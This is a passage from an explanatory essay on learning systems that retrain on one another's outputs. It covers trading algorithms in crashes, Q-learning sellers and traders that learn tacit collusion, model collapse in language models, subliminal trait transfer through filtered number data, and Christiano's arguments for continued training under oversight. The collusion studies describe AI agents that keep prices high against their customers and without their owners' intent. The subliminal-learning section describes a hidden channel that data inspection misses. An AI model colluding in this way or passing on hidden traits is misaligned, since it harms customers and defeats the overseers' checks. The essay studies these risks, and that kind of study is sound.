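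Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012) give some support to the official view in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*. They compared the price falls in five crashes with those a general model predicts from the size of the sales. The 2010 fall was larger than predicted and temporary, which they take as a sign that rapid selling has an extra, short-lived effect on prices.

Kirilenko and colleagues also changed how they described the role of high-frequency traders in the crash. In an early version of their study, they concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but "exacerbated market volatility". In a 2014 version, they wrote that the traders contributed to the crash by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The abstract of the published paper reports only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. These statements are compatible, because a program can make a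 fall worse by trading as it usually does.

In 2015, the CFTC filed a complaint against another suspect, the British trader Navinder Singh Sarao. He had been spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders and then cancelling them. According to the CFTC's summary of the complaint, his program ran for over two hours right up to the sharp fall and put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the price. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a settlement in which he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on several days, including the day of the crash. This is a weaker claim than that he caused the crash, and Fortune (2016) noted that broader circumstances clearly also played a major role. His orders could only have an effect because other traders and their programs reacted to them.

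One explanation is that there was too little coupling. Arbitrageurs buy a security where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which links the markets where it trades and lets a large seller in one of them reach buyers in all. Another study called *The Flash Crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, reports "suggestive evidence" that this link broke, leaving the seller dependent on the few buyers in one market. An article in INSEAD Knowledge about the research adds that prices in different markets had diverged just before the crash, and that the shares for which arbitrage failed first were the first to crash. If that is right, the reactions between algorithms had been spreading the shock across many buyers until some of those reactions stopped. The sell program may have been dangerous both because it was tied to trading volume and because it had lost its connection to buyers in other markets.

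### August 2007 and similar strategies

Algorithms can also affect one another by holding the same assets. In August 2007, several hedge funds that used statistical models to choose shares suffered large losses within a few days. These funds buy some shares and bet against others, so movements of the whole market should roughly cancel out. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same type, which buys the previous day's losers and bets against its winners. Without any borrowing, the strategy lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on 7, 8 and 9 August, then gained 5.92% on the 10th.

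Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps because of losses elsewhere. Its sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and those funds then sold as well. The quick rebound fits this account, since prices pushed down by forced sales tend to recover when the selling ends. Khandani and Lo acknowledge that the evidence is indirect.

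Borrowing can make this loop strong. Suppose a fund holds $8 of shares for each $1 of its own money and aims to keep that ratio. If its shares fall by 1%, it loses 8 cents of each dollar of its own money and has to sell about 7% of its holdings to restore the ratio. If prices fall by 0.1% whenever all such funds sell 1% of their holdings, the first fall of 1% leads to another of 0.7%, then 0.49%, and eventually to a total of 3.3%. If the price effect is 0.15% instead, each fall is 5% larger than the one before. But if only half the money in these shares belongs to funds that react this way, each fall is about half the size of the one before, and the falls die out.

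The selling came from fixed limits on risk and borrowing, so this too was a fast loop. Learning may still have contributed, because funds that fit similar models to the same price history tend to choose similar shares. Retraining can therefore raise the gain of a fast loop long before a sell-off, and freezing the models just before it starts would not remove the danger.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

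To see the slow loop at work, economists have mostly had to build it themselves. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simulated sellers learn prices by Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation. In the main experiment there are two sellers and 15 possible prices. The situation is the pair of prices from the previous round, so each table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After charging price p in situation s, a seller updates one entry:

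new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation).

Here α is the learning rate, and δ = 0.95 is the weight of the next round relative to the present one. Sellers usually charge the price with the highest score but sometimes try one at random, less often as time goes on. Each seller's profit depends on the other's price, so each learns from data that the other keeps changing.

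In the market studied by Calvano and colleagues, each unit costs 1 to make. If two sellers competed, each choosing the most profitable reply to the other's price, both would charge about 1.47. A single owner of both sellers would charge about 1.92. They measured average profit on a scale from 0% at the competitive level to 100% at the single owner's level. Across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of experimentation, the two sellers reached 70% to 90%. In a representative setting they reached 85%, so each seller earned about 44% more profit than under competition. On the same scale, three sellers reached 64% and four reached 56%.

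Nobody told the sellers to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices. The researchers revealed what the sellers had learned by forcing one to undercut the other for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to their original high prices.

This retaliation can make undercutting unprofitable. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per round at a high price and 6 at the competitive price, while a seller that undercuts its rival earns 15 for one round, a gain of 5. If retaliation then holds both sellers at 6 for two rounds, and the undercutting seller values each round at 95% of the one before, it loses 4 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.90, or about 7.4 in present value. If it values each round at only half the one before, even endless retaliation would cost it no more than 4, so undercutting would be profitable. In the simulations, too, profits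 fell when the sellers gave less weight to the future.

The slow loop of learning produced the rules for a fast loop, in which the sellers react to each other's prices. Once learning ended, each seller had a fixed rule for responding to the other's last price, and small disturbances to those prices died out. The two learners converged very well, better than three Cournot firms that overshoot together, but their customers paid higher prices. A regulator that monitored such a market for volatility would find nothing wrong. Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as a separate class of multi-agent failure because the agents cooperate where other people need them to compete.

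It is less certain that real sellers would reach the same result. Learning typically took 400,000 rounds or more, which is over a thousand years if prices change daily, or nine months if they change every minute. The simulated sellers also eventually stopped experimenting, which made it easier for their pricing rules to settle. Sellers that kept trying new prices would keep disturbing one another's data.

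Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They could not observe which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how stations set their prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both appeared to have adopted the software but not if only one had. The rise began about a year after adoption. That delay suggests that the algorithms were learning to price high, although the owners may also have been learning how to use them. This is probably the closest that field data have come to showing an effect of coupled learners, and the data show a gradual rise in margins with no crash or chaos.

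### Prices that cycle after learning stops

Learned rules can also make prices oscillate. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two Q-learning sellers of identical goods that took turns setting prices, each keeping its price fixed while the other responded. When only a few prices were available, the sellers often settled on one high price. As more prices became available, the sellers increasingly ended in cycles, in which prices fell step by step and then jumped back up. Average prices were still above the competitive level.

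Suppose two sellers can set prices from 1 to 6, production is free and buyers always choose the cheaper seller. Starting from 6, the sellers undercut each other one step at a time until both charge 1. A seller that cared only about the next sale would stay at 1 and share the market. One that looks further ahead may raise its price to 6, briefly lose all its sales, and wait for its rival to move up to 5, after which both can sell at higher prices for several rounds. The prices over such a cycle (6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 again) average about 3.1.

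Prices can keep cycling in this way after the scores in both tables have stopped changing, just as profnath's and bordeebook's fixed multipliers produced exploding prices. Someone who sees only the prices cannot tell this kind of cycle from one in which the sellers keep relearning their rules, as the sender and the spam filter do. Slower retraining can reduce overshooting by sellers that are still learning, but it has no effect on a cycle produced by fixed rules.

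### Traders that learn to trade less

Noise in financial markets makes it harder to tell whether a rival has stopped cooperating. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders who know something about an asset's true value and use Q-learning to learn how much to trade on it. Other investors trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price after seeing total orders. A trader who buys a lot pushes the price towards the true value, which reduces the profit for everyone with the same information. The traders would all gain if they all traded less, but each has an incentive to trade more.

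The simulated traders held back, and they earned more than they would have under competition. Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened. In markets with little noise, the traders learned to treat an unexpected price movement as a sign that somebody had traded too much, and they responded by trading aggressively for a while. Calvano's sellers retaliated in much the same way.

Where noise was greater, the traders held back because of a flaw in how they learned. For example, a cautious trade might always earn 2, while an aggressive one earns either 13 or −7 with equal chances, so 3 on average. A learner that first earns 13 from the aggressive trade will repeat it, and further results will bring its estimate down to about 3. A learner that first gets −7 will switch to the cautious trade and may never find out that it was unlucky. If all the traders share this bias toward caution, they all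 become too cautious and collectively profit from it.

The second mechanism does not depend on threats or on any understanding of rivals, so a search for signs of retaliation would miss it. In both cases the traders' behavior settles, but prices reveal less of what the traders know, which harms everybody who relies on those prices. Better algorithms might not remove the problem, because a learner that experimented enough to overcome its excessive caution might become better at the first mechanism, which relies on threats. It is unclear how well either result carries over to real trading firms, whose models are far more complex and differ from one another.

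### What regulators fear, and what they have seen

Financial authorities worry mainly about herding, meaning many firms making the same trades at the same time. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that wider use of AI could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike in a crisis, which would amplify shocks. It also considered trading models that learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, and models that collude without their managers' intent or knowledge. These last two risks depend on models learning, whereas herding requires only a fast feedback loop.

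The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* (October 2024) examined exchange-traded funds that use AI. These funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds typically took more than a year. The AI funds also traded more when markets were in turmoil, which could point to herd-like selling in a crisis. This does not show that the funds' models were learning from one another's trades, because models with fixed parameters would produce the same pattern if they reacted to the same news.

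In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed correlated behaviour among the main dangers of AI. Its October 2025 follow-up, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, dealt largely with how to measure such dangers and said that the authorities' monitoring was at an early stage. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) works through a hypothetical electricity market in which trading agents herd, collude tacitly and produce chaotic prices. Such scenarios are useful for deciding what to look for.

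No inquiry into the fly book, the flash crash or August 2007 blamed models retraining on one another's trades or prices. This is only weak evidence that retraining is harmless, because all three episodes predate most of today's learning systems and investigators were not looking for retraining effects. A slow feedback loop would also be harder to notice than a crash. It might appear as a gradual rise in margins over a year, as at the petrol stations, or as portfolios that grow more alike until an ordinary shock hits them all.

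To trace an event to retraining, investigators would need to know when each firm's parameters changed and which data changed them, and order logs do not contain this information. They could then rerun the event in simulation with all parameters frozen and see whether it still happened. The algorithms themselves would have to trade again in the simulation, because the recorded orders already contain each firm's reactions to the others' updates. Competing firms would therefore have to hand over working copies of their algorithms.

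## Language models trained on each other's outputs

Trading firms keep the data they use to update their algorithms private, but some of the data used to train language models is public. A growing share of the text that developers can collect for training comes from language models. Models are coupled learners when the text each one writes ends up, directly or through other models, in the others' training data.

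### How one model's text reaches another

The open web is the broadest route by which language models' outputs reach other models' training data. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined more than 5 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The researchers corrected for errors made by programs that detect AI text, partly by checking how often the programs flagged pages from before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the sites that other sites link to most and 27.5% on the sites they link to least.

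These figures don't measure how much chatbot text is in training data. They count a page that a person wrote and a chatbot polished the same as one that a chatbot wrote from scratch, and developers choose which pages to use. But many developers can train on the same pages. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) compared published descriptions of training data and found that early versions of GPT, Llama and several other models drew on many of the same sources, including Common Crawl and Wikipedia. After 2023, developers mostly stopped publishing such details.

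Developers also deliberately train on other models' text. Orca learned from answers written by ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Phi-3 relied heavily on text from larger models (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026, *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*). If several developers train on the same synthetic dataset, their models all learn from the model or models that wrote it.

Training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This is one company's allegation against its competitors, and it does not include how much of the text was used for training. Anthropic also says leading developers routinely distil their own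 models into smaller ones.

In distillation alone, the teacher influences the student but not the reverse, and one-way influence cannot destabilise learners that would each settle on their own. A feedback loop forms if the student's text later enters the teacher's training data, most likely through the web. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) describes this route.

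### One model and its own text

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in models trained over generations on model-made data. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable if models train only on such data. This is partly because rare things disappear. Suppose one text in 1,000 contains a certain word, and each generation learns from 1,000 texts written by the one before. The first batch has a 37% chance of not containing the word, and a model that learns only from that batch cannot pass the word on.

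Sampling errors also add up. If a model is a single number, an average that each generation estimates from a fresh batch of the previous generation's output, then every estimate equals the last one plus a new sampling error. The expected squared error therefore grows in proportion to the number of generations. In the response matrix, the learner's effect on itself is exactly 1, so nothing moves the estimate back towards the true average.

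Keeping the old data changes this. If the developer adds each new batch to all the earlier ones, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the pool, and its sampling error moves the estimate only a tenth as far. The expected squared error can then never exceed

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6,

or about 1.64 times the error of the first model, which learned from real data. Vu and colleagues cite recent work claiming that the same limit applies to a very wide class of models.

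In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) tested how much fresh human text is needed to prevent losses in quality and diversity. In each of 20 generations, they fine-tuned one of four small base models on 4,000 texts from a pool, then added new human texts and some texts the model had generated to the pool. With tweets, quality and diversity barely changed when one in 16 of the new texts was synthetic. Both fell when the share was one in eight and fell further at one in four, but the losses stopped growing beyond one in two.

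These thresholds are hard to apply to the web's 24%. Results differed for other kinds of text, and for Wikipedia articles the losses were largest at intermediate shares. Kovač and colleagues also found that human text from one type of site had little effect on what the models wrote in the style of another. Parts of the web may therefore degrade at different rates, even if the same models train on all of them.

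### Private, public and generated data

Retraining on a shared pool of generated text can also teach models something new. Vu and colleagues studied K developers who each have private data, such as a collection of maths problems, as well as public data that they all share. In each round, every model writes new text, and the developers put all of it in a common pool. Each developer then retrains on a mixture governed by two numbers:

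- generated text has weight α, split equally among the K models that wrote it;
- private data have weight (1 − α)β;
- public data have weight (1 − α)(1 − β).

Under the paper's formulas, with three developers and α = β = 0.5, a quarter of the weight goes to private data, a quarter to public data, and a sixth to each model's generated text. One passage of the paper's prose defines β the other way round.

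For linear regression, the paper derives exactly how far each model's expected parameters depend on each original dataset. The matrix M records these dependences, and with constant weights it changes from round to round according to

new M = P + Q × old M.

P contains what the models relearn each round from real data, and Q contains what reaches them through generated text, so Q is the response matrix of this system. M converges if the spectral radius of Q is below 1. The models converge for any β and any α below 1 if each model's generated text covers the same subjects as its private data, in the same proportions. At α = 1, when no real data remain, the sampling error grows with every generation, as it does for a single model.

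At the start, M has a zero wherever a model has never learned from another developer's private data. Later rounds fill in these zeros. Suppose the correct value of a maths parameter is 1. Model 2 has maths data and starts at 1, while model 1 has no maths data of its own and starts at 0. Both answer maths questions in the common pool, and α is 0.5. Model 1 learns maths only from the pool, so it moves to the pool's average of 0.5. Model 2 combines that average with its own data and drops to 0.75. The models move to 0.63 and 0.81 in the next round, then to 0.72 and 0.86, and both eventually converge to 1. Model 1 benefits from model 2's private data without training on it directly, but learning from model 1's answers makes model 2 temporarily worse at maths.

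Vu and colleagues then tested three copies of a real language model, OPT-350m, which has 350 million parameters. One copy had school maths problems as its private data, and the other two each had a different set of science questions. A collection of books represented the public data. The copies retrained for 15 generations, each time on 12,500 samples, with α and β set to 0, 0.5 or 1.

With α at 0.5, models improved on tasks for which they had no private data. In one comparison, a model's loss on another model's task was about 3 without generated text in its training mixture and about 2 with it, the same as the loss of the model that specialised in that task. But the models' performance on each task also became nearly uniform, whatever the value of β. This is homogenisation, in which different models become more alike in outputs or performance. It is welcome when all the models get better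 at maths, but less so if it also removes differences in style or viewpoint, which the experiment did not measure.

The experiment's design probably explains part of the size of the gain. Each model wrote its text in response to prompts from its own private dataset, so every developer got from the pool a set of specialist questions answered by a model trained in that specialty, which is better targeted than text on the web.

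### Why averaging does not oscillate

A version with one number per model shows where the uniformity comes from. Each developer's real data, private and public together, would put its model at a certain value, its anchor. In every round, the developer mixes this anchor with the average of all the current models:

new model = (1 − s) × anchor + s × group average.

The weight s corresponds to α. Suppose three developers have anchors of 0, 3 and 9, which average 4. If s is 0.5, each model settles halfway between its anchor and 4.

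| Weight s on the group average | Models settle at | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 3, 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2, 3.5, 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.6, 3.9, 4.5 | 0.9 |

The group average is the same for all the models, so they differ only because their anchors differ, and the gap between any two models shrinks to 1 − s times its original size.

Suppose a faulty update moves the first model from 2 to 8. The group average rises from 4 to 6, and after the next round the models are at 3, 4.5 and 7.5, each 1 too high. The error then halves every round, to 0.5 and then 0.25. One developer's mistake affects all three models, but they return to equilibrium without overshooting. Theocharis's firms overshot because each cut its output when its rivals produced more, whereas each model here moves in the same direction as the others.

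The argument holds even when the weights are unequal. Regardless of which developers use whose text, each model's error is s times a weighted average of the previous round's errors. If no weight is negative, that average cannot be larger than the largest error in it. When s is below 1, the largest error in the group therefore shrinks to at most s times its previous size each round, which rules out both divergence and a lasting cycle. Errors can still alternate between models as they shrink. For example, if two models use only each other's text and their own anchors, with s at 0.5, each model's error is half the other's error from the previous round.

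The network does affect how alike the models become. Wei and colleagues show that models stay more distinct if they fall into groups that rarely use each other's text. Suppose four developers each train on half real data and half generated text, and the real data has an anchor of 0 for two of them and 9 for the other two. If all four draw their generated text from one shared pool, the gap between the pairs falls from 9 to 4.5. If each developer takes 90% of its generated text from its own pair, the gap falls only to 7.5. This might describe two language communities whose models train mostly on web text in their own language.

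This arithmetic describes averages of the models' outputs, but a neural network's parameters can react more strongly. Wei and colleagues prove a stability condition that multiplies each link in the network of models by a local amplification factor. This factor grows with the amount of generated data and shrinks as the curvature of the loss increases. If the factors are large, the condition fails and, as with the earlier conditions on joint retraining, stability is no longer guaranteed.

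They also tested four image generators that retrained on each other's pictures. Image quality fell as the share of generated pictures rose, whether or not the models were connected. When the generators had different real data, denser connections made their output more similar, as the theory predicts. Generators that retrained in isolation stayed different, but partly because they were breaking down in different ways, so a large difference between models is not always a sign of healthy variety.

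A cycle in generated text does not always mean that learners are oscillating. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) asked models to rephrase a sentence repeatedly. When a model always chose the most likely next word, it often fell into a short loop. In one case, the output alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Freezing the parameters would not stop this fast loop, because it involves no retraining.

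### When real data run out

If s reaches 1, the anchors disappear. The three models move to their common average, and nothing pulls them back to any particular value. Sampling errors then make them drift together, just as a single model drifts when it trains only on its own output.

Averaging can produce a permanent cycle. If two models start at 0 and 9 and each trains only on the other's text, they swap values every round forever. If each model instead gives 10% of the weight to its own text, the difference between them still changes sign every round but shrinks by a fifth each time, so their values converge.

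Real data somewhere in the system may not be enough to prevent collapse. Wu and colleagues represent the learners as a network with an arrow from each source of text to each model that learns from it. They define collapse as a model's error growing without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. A model can avoid this without seeing any real data itself if all its sources can be traced back to something stable, such as real data or a model that no longer changes. But if one of its sources is a group of models that train only on each other, the model collapses too, even if most of its own data are real.

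The theorem identifies which models will eventually fail, but developers also need to know when, because such a collapse can be very slow. Suppose a developer gives 90% of the weight to real data and 10% to text from a model that trains only on its own output. That model's expected squared error grows by one unit per round, where a unit is the squared error from a single batch of training data. The developer's model takes on a tenth of the error, and so a hundredth of the squared error. Its squared error therefore takes 100 rounds to grow by one unit, which is a century if the developer retrains once a year.

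### When developers steer away from rivals

The guarantee against cycles also requires every weight to be zero or positive. A developer that filters out its rivals' text gives that text a weight of zero, which weakens the coupling and keeps the models more distinct. A negative weight would mean training a model to be unlike its rivals, perhaps to give it a recognisable style.

Suppose each of the three developers places its model beyond its anchor, away from its two rivals, by half the distance between the anchor and the average of the rivals' models. With anchors of 0, 3 and 9, the models settle at −4, 2 and 14, twice as far apart as the anchors, but they overshoot on the way. If all three models are one unit too high, each developer moves its model to half a unit too low, then to a quarter of a unit too high. If developers used the full distance, a shared error would alternate forever,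 as it did for three Cournot firms, and if they used more than that, the swings would grow.

Unlike in Theocharis's market, adding developers would not lower this threshold, because each developer reacts to its rivals' average, not their total. Steering away is hypothetical, because neither Wei and colleagues nor Vu and colleagues allow negative weights in their models.

### One model or many

Models can learn more from one another's outputs when they differ. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether such differences can slow collapse. They varied the number of models while keeping the total amount of text and computing fixed. They divided a set of Wikipedia articles at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model, either OPT-125m or GPT-2. After fine-tuning on its share, each copy generated continuations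 of the passages in that share. The researchers then shuffled all the generated text and divided it equally among the copies for the next round. After each of ten rounds, they measured how well the models predicted real articles they had not trained on.

The best number of models depended on how long the process ran. A single model with all the text did best on average over the first two rounds for GPT-2 and the first three for OPT-125m. Four models did best on average over ten rounds in both families. The group of 16 started badly because each copy had only a sixteenth of the text, but it improved over time while the single model got much worse. With OPT-350m, which is almost three times as large as OPT-125m, 16 models did best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real articles in each round narrowed the differences between the groups but didn't change the pattern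 much.

Hodel and West attribute this to how much a particular model can still learn from a text. A model's own output mostly repeats what it has already learned, while another model's output may not. A simpler effect is that each of 16 models trains on only a sixteenth of the text, so bad text does less damage to each. Hodel and West accept that both effects contribute, and report follow-up tests in which neither the amount of data nor the number of models fully explained the results.

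The averaging example suggests that the benefit should fade as the models grow more alike. But it had not faded by the end of the longest run, with OPT-125m, where the best number of models was still rising after ten rounds. A developer acting alone would have little reason to create this variety, because giving up most of its data would leave it with a worse model than its rivals at first, and the benefit would come several generations later and go to everyone.

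### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers who inspect another model's text before training on it may still fail to limit that model's influence. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported one such case, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy named cats unusually often when asked for its favourite animal.

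Nief and colleagues found the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3.1. It also depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. With LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, the effect was strongest when that set was of intermediate size, though the best size varied by animal. The effect disappeared when the researchers retrained all the parameters.

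The effect also depended on the standing instructions given with the question. Without fine-tuning, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. One copy fine-tuned on numbers from a wolf-loving model mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training examples, but in only 12.9% when the test had no standing instructions.

For coupled learners, a hidden channel of this kind would be an entry in the response matrix that nobody could find by reading the data. Given the replication, the channel is unlikely to be strong when developers train a new model from scratch, because they train all the parameters and use text from many contexts. It remains a possible problem when developers use low-cost methods such as LoRA to fine-tune a model on another copy's output. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using OpenAI's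 own fine-tuning service. OpenAI has not published how that service works, so it is unknown whether the LoRA explanation applies there.

### From small models to frontier training

Nobody has run these experiments on the largest models, and Hodel and West consider it infeasible. They estimate that leading models have trillions of parameters and train on about a million times as much text as theirs did. Scale may not offer protection, since the larger model in their experiments got worse faster when it trained alone. However, they compared only two sizes, both tiny by current standards.

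Most of these experiments fine-tuned an existing model on a narrow set of texts, and several gave it little or no new human text after the start. Commercial developers, by contrast, reuse old data and collect new text written by both people and models. Ten or fifteen generations would also take them a long time, since GPT-1 to GPT-4 were only four. The small experiments are therefore better evidence of the direction of the changes than of their speed, and the best number of models in one of them is not evidence of how many companies the industry needs.

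Evidence from large models in use is hard to interpret. A study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Vu and colleagues, found that many language models give similar creative answers. Averaging would produce this result, but so would training on many of the same websites, which developers have always done. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how much of each model's training data came from the other models, and developers no longer publish that.

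The averaging argument does not depend on size. It requires only that a model that sees more of a certain kind of text will write more of it, which is likely to be true of any model that learns by imitation. This is less clear for training by reward, in which a developer has the model produce many answers and reinforces those that score best. If the score depends on whether users prefer an answer to a rival model's, a change in one model could push another towards it or away from it, so the weights in the average need not be positive.

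## Whether retraining can correct errors while other systems retrain

Developers can respond to a deployed system's errors by labelling the bad outputs and retraining it. If this correction is reliable, the system does not have to be ready for every future situation at release, because retraining will adapt it to whatever happens. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made this argument in several essays, mostly for one system in a changing world. Other systems that retrain in the same world can undermine the argument, because each system's correction changes the conditions that the others have just trained for.

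### The argument for continued training

In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care instead about average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When conditions change, the system may behave badly until it has trained on the new cases. If each bad decision does little harm, so does the whole period of adaptation. Christiano does not claim that all real deployments are low-stakes. He isolates this case so that researchers can study what to train a system to do separately from how to prevent catastrophes.

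In the formal version, the goal is for the system to lose at most a constant times ρk√T compared with an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as people intend. Here ρ is the largest possible loss from one decision, k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can use what it has learned from one, and T is the total number of decisions. If the constant, ρ and k are all 1, the limit is 10 over 100 decisions and 100 over 10,000, so the limit per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01. With a delay of 30 decisions, the limit over 10,000 decisions rises to 3,000, or 0.3 per decision.

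The loss from a decision includes its long-run effects. It is the drop in the value of the whole history when the system's actual decision replaces an aligned one, with all earlier decisions already replaced and all later ones still aligned. If the value of a fully aligned history falls from 100 to 98 with the first replacement, to 97 with the second, and stays at 97 with the third, the individual losses are 2, 1 and 0, which add up to the total loss of 3. A system that keeps these losses low on average therefore does nearly as well as the aligned model. Gradient descent meets a bound of this kind when losses are convex. Christiano has no proof for neural networks, but considers the experiments he knows of broadly consistent with such a bound.

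The argument assumes that people notice errors and label them correctly, that no single error does great harm before the next update, and that the next period resembles the one the system has just trained on. Coupling can weaken all three assumptions, but it mainly threatens the last.

### What correct labels leave out

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes that people label a random sample of a system's live decisions and continuously train the system on them. Decisions are picked for checking at random after the system has made them, so it cannot behave differently in the cases that people check. The sample stays representative even when other learners change the cases, because the labelled cases come from the same period as the rest.

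A correct label for a decision can still leave out the decision's effect on other systems. Suppose a lender approves a loan and the borrower repays. A reviewer will label the approval correct, even if the new entry in the borrower's record later misleads a second lender's model. Christiano's measure of cost would include that harm, but he concedes that nobody can calculate it exactly, since some consequences take years to appear. He also warns in *Low-stakes alignment* that a situation can deteriorate through many small steps that people do not understand, even if every decision is low-stakes. A slow rise in prices among sellers that learn from one another would be an example.

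Coupling can also affect the labels. Christiano's *Synthesizing training data* describes a daily schedule in which people who need AI assistance with training use the previous day's model. They could also use another company's model. If that model has learned from the outputs under review, it may make the same errors and therefore approve them. People can guard against this by checking some labels without AI assistance, at least for tasks they can judge themselves.

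### Harm before the next update

Whether the stakes are low depends on all the systems together. Christiano's condition is that none of the AI systems in the world can quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources. Ordinary losses also have to be added up across systems. Suppose each of ten lenders can lose at most 1% of the banking system's capital before its next update. One lender's error is tolerable, but if all ten have learned the same error from shared data, the loss could reach 10%. The slowest learner also affects how long the harm lasts. A lender that retrains daily can fix its own mistake by the next day, but a rival that trained on the resulting records and updates monthly may keep acting on what it learned from them for weeks.

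A limit of 100 on the total loss over 10,000 decisions would still allow 100 very bad decisions in a row. *Online guarantees and AI control*, also by Christiano, describes how a predictor could get every important prediction wrong and still match people's total score by beating them on many trivial details. Christiano calls this behaviour very unnatural. Coupled learners can make errors in clusters for a more ordinary reason, which is that one rival's update can make many decisions wrong at once.

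Some errors are unacceptable even once, and retraining cannot repair those, whether or not other systems are learning. Christiano's example in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) is a self-driving car that speeds up in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He proposes training an adversary to play the part of the environment and search for situations that lead to disaster, so that the system can learn from them before it meets real ones. With coupled learners, the adversary would also have to imitate the other systems, including models that their owners have not yet released. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour, which is dangerous if some errors are permanent. Their learner instead asks a mentor for help and applies what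 it learns to similar situations.

### When the next period differs from the last

*Synthesizing training data* describes changes caused by introducing machine-learning systems as the most interesting kind, and as especially hard to handle with traditional techniques. Coupled learners produce such changes with every update. A single learner can also change its own data, but its operator decides when that happens.

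Accurate labels do not solve this problem, because only part of a learner's error after an update comes from its limited sample. The rest is the distance that the best response has moved since the learner collected its data. Suppose the limited sample puts a model 1 unit off and the other learners' updates put it 10 units off. With 100 times as many labels, the sampling error falls to 0.1 and the other 10 units remain. In Theocharis's market, three firms with perfect data never reduced their shared error.

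Retraining faster helps an operator only if its rivals do not speed up too. An operator that retrains daily while its rivals retrain monthly has outdated data about one day in 30, but if the rivals also start retraining daily, its data are outdated every day.

A learner might instead try to anticipate the changes. Christiano favours no-regret guarantees. These help little if every fixed predictor does badly, but the developer can also compare the learner with predictors that use the date or recent trends. Adding these candidates increases regret only slightly when each new observation shows how well every candidate would have done, because regret then grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is about 7 for 1,000 candidates and 14 for a million. When a learner's own outputs change the data, however, it may have to deploy a candidate to find out how good that candidate is,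 and regret then typically grows in proportion to the number of candidates. A coupled learner faces this harder case whenever its predictions change the other models and, through them, its own future data.

Another response is to keep asking people for demonstrations. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed a learner that imitates a human demonstrator and stays reliable when its own actions change the situations it meets. The drawback is that training never ends, since the learner can always ask for more demonstrations. This keeps the learner close to the demonstrator, but if other systems have just changed the environment, the demonstrator may not know what to do either.

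Christiano also describes a warning system that uses a second model, trained to distinguish training data from live data. If this model assigns more than 99% probability to a case being unlike the training data, the system stops and alerts the user. He notes that it would reject too many cases, since a visible calendar is enough to show that the date is not in the training data. Among coupled learners, the second model could detect that the data had changed after a rival's update, but not who had changed them. To reduce the rejections, he proposes another model that generates the next day's data in advance for the system to train on. That model would have to predict updates that other companies had not yet made.

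### When the premise becomes truer each round

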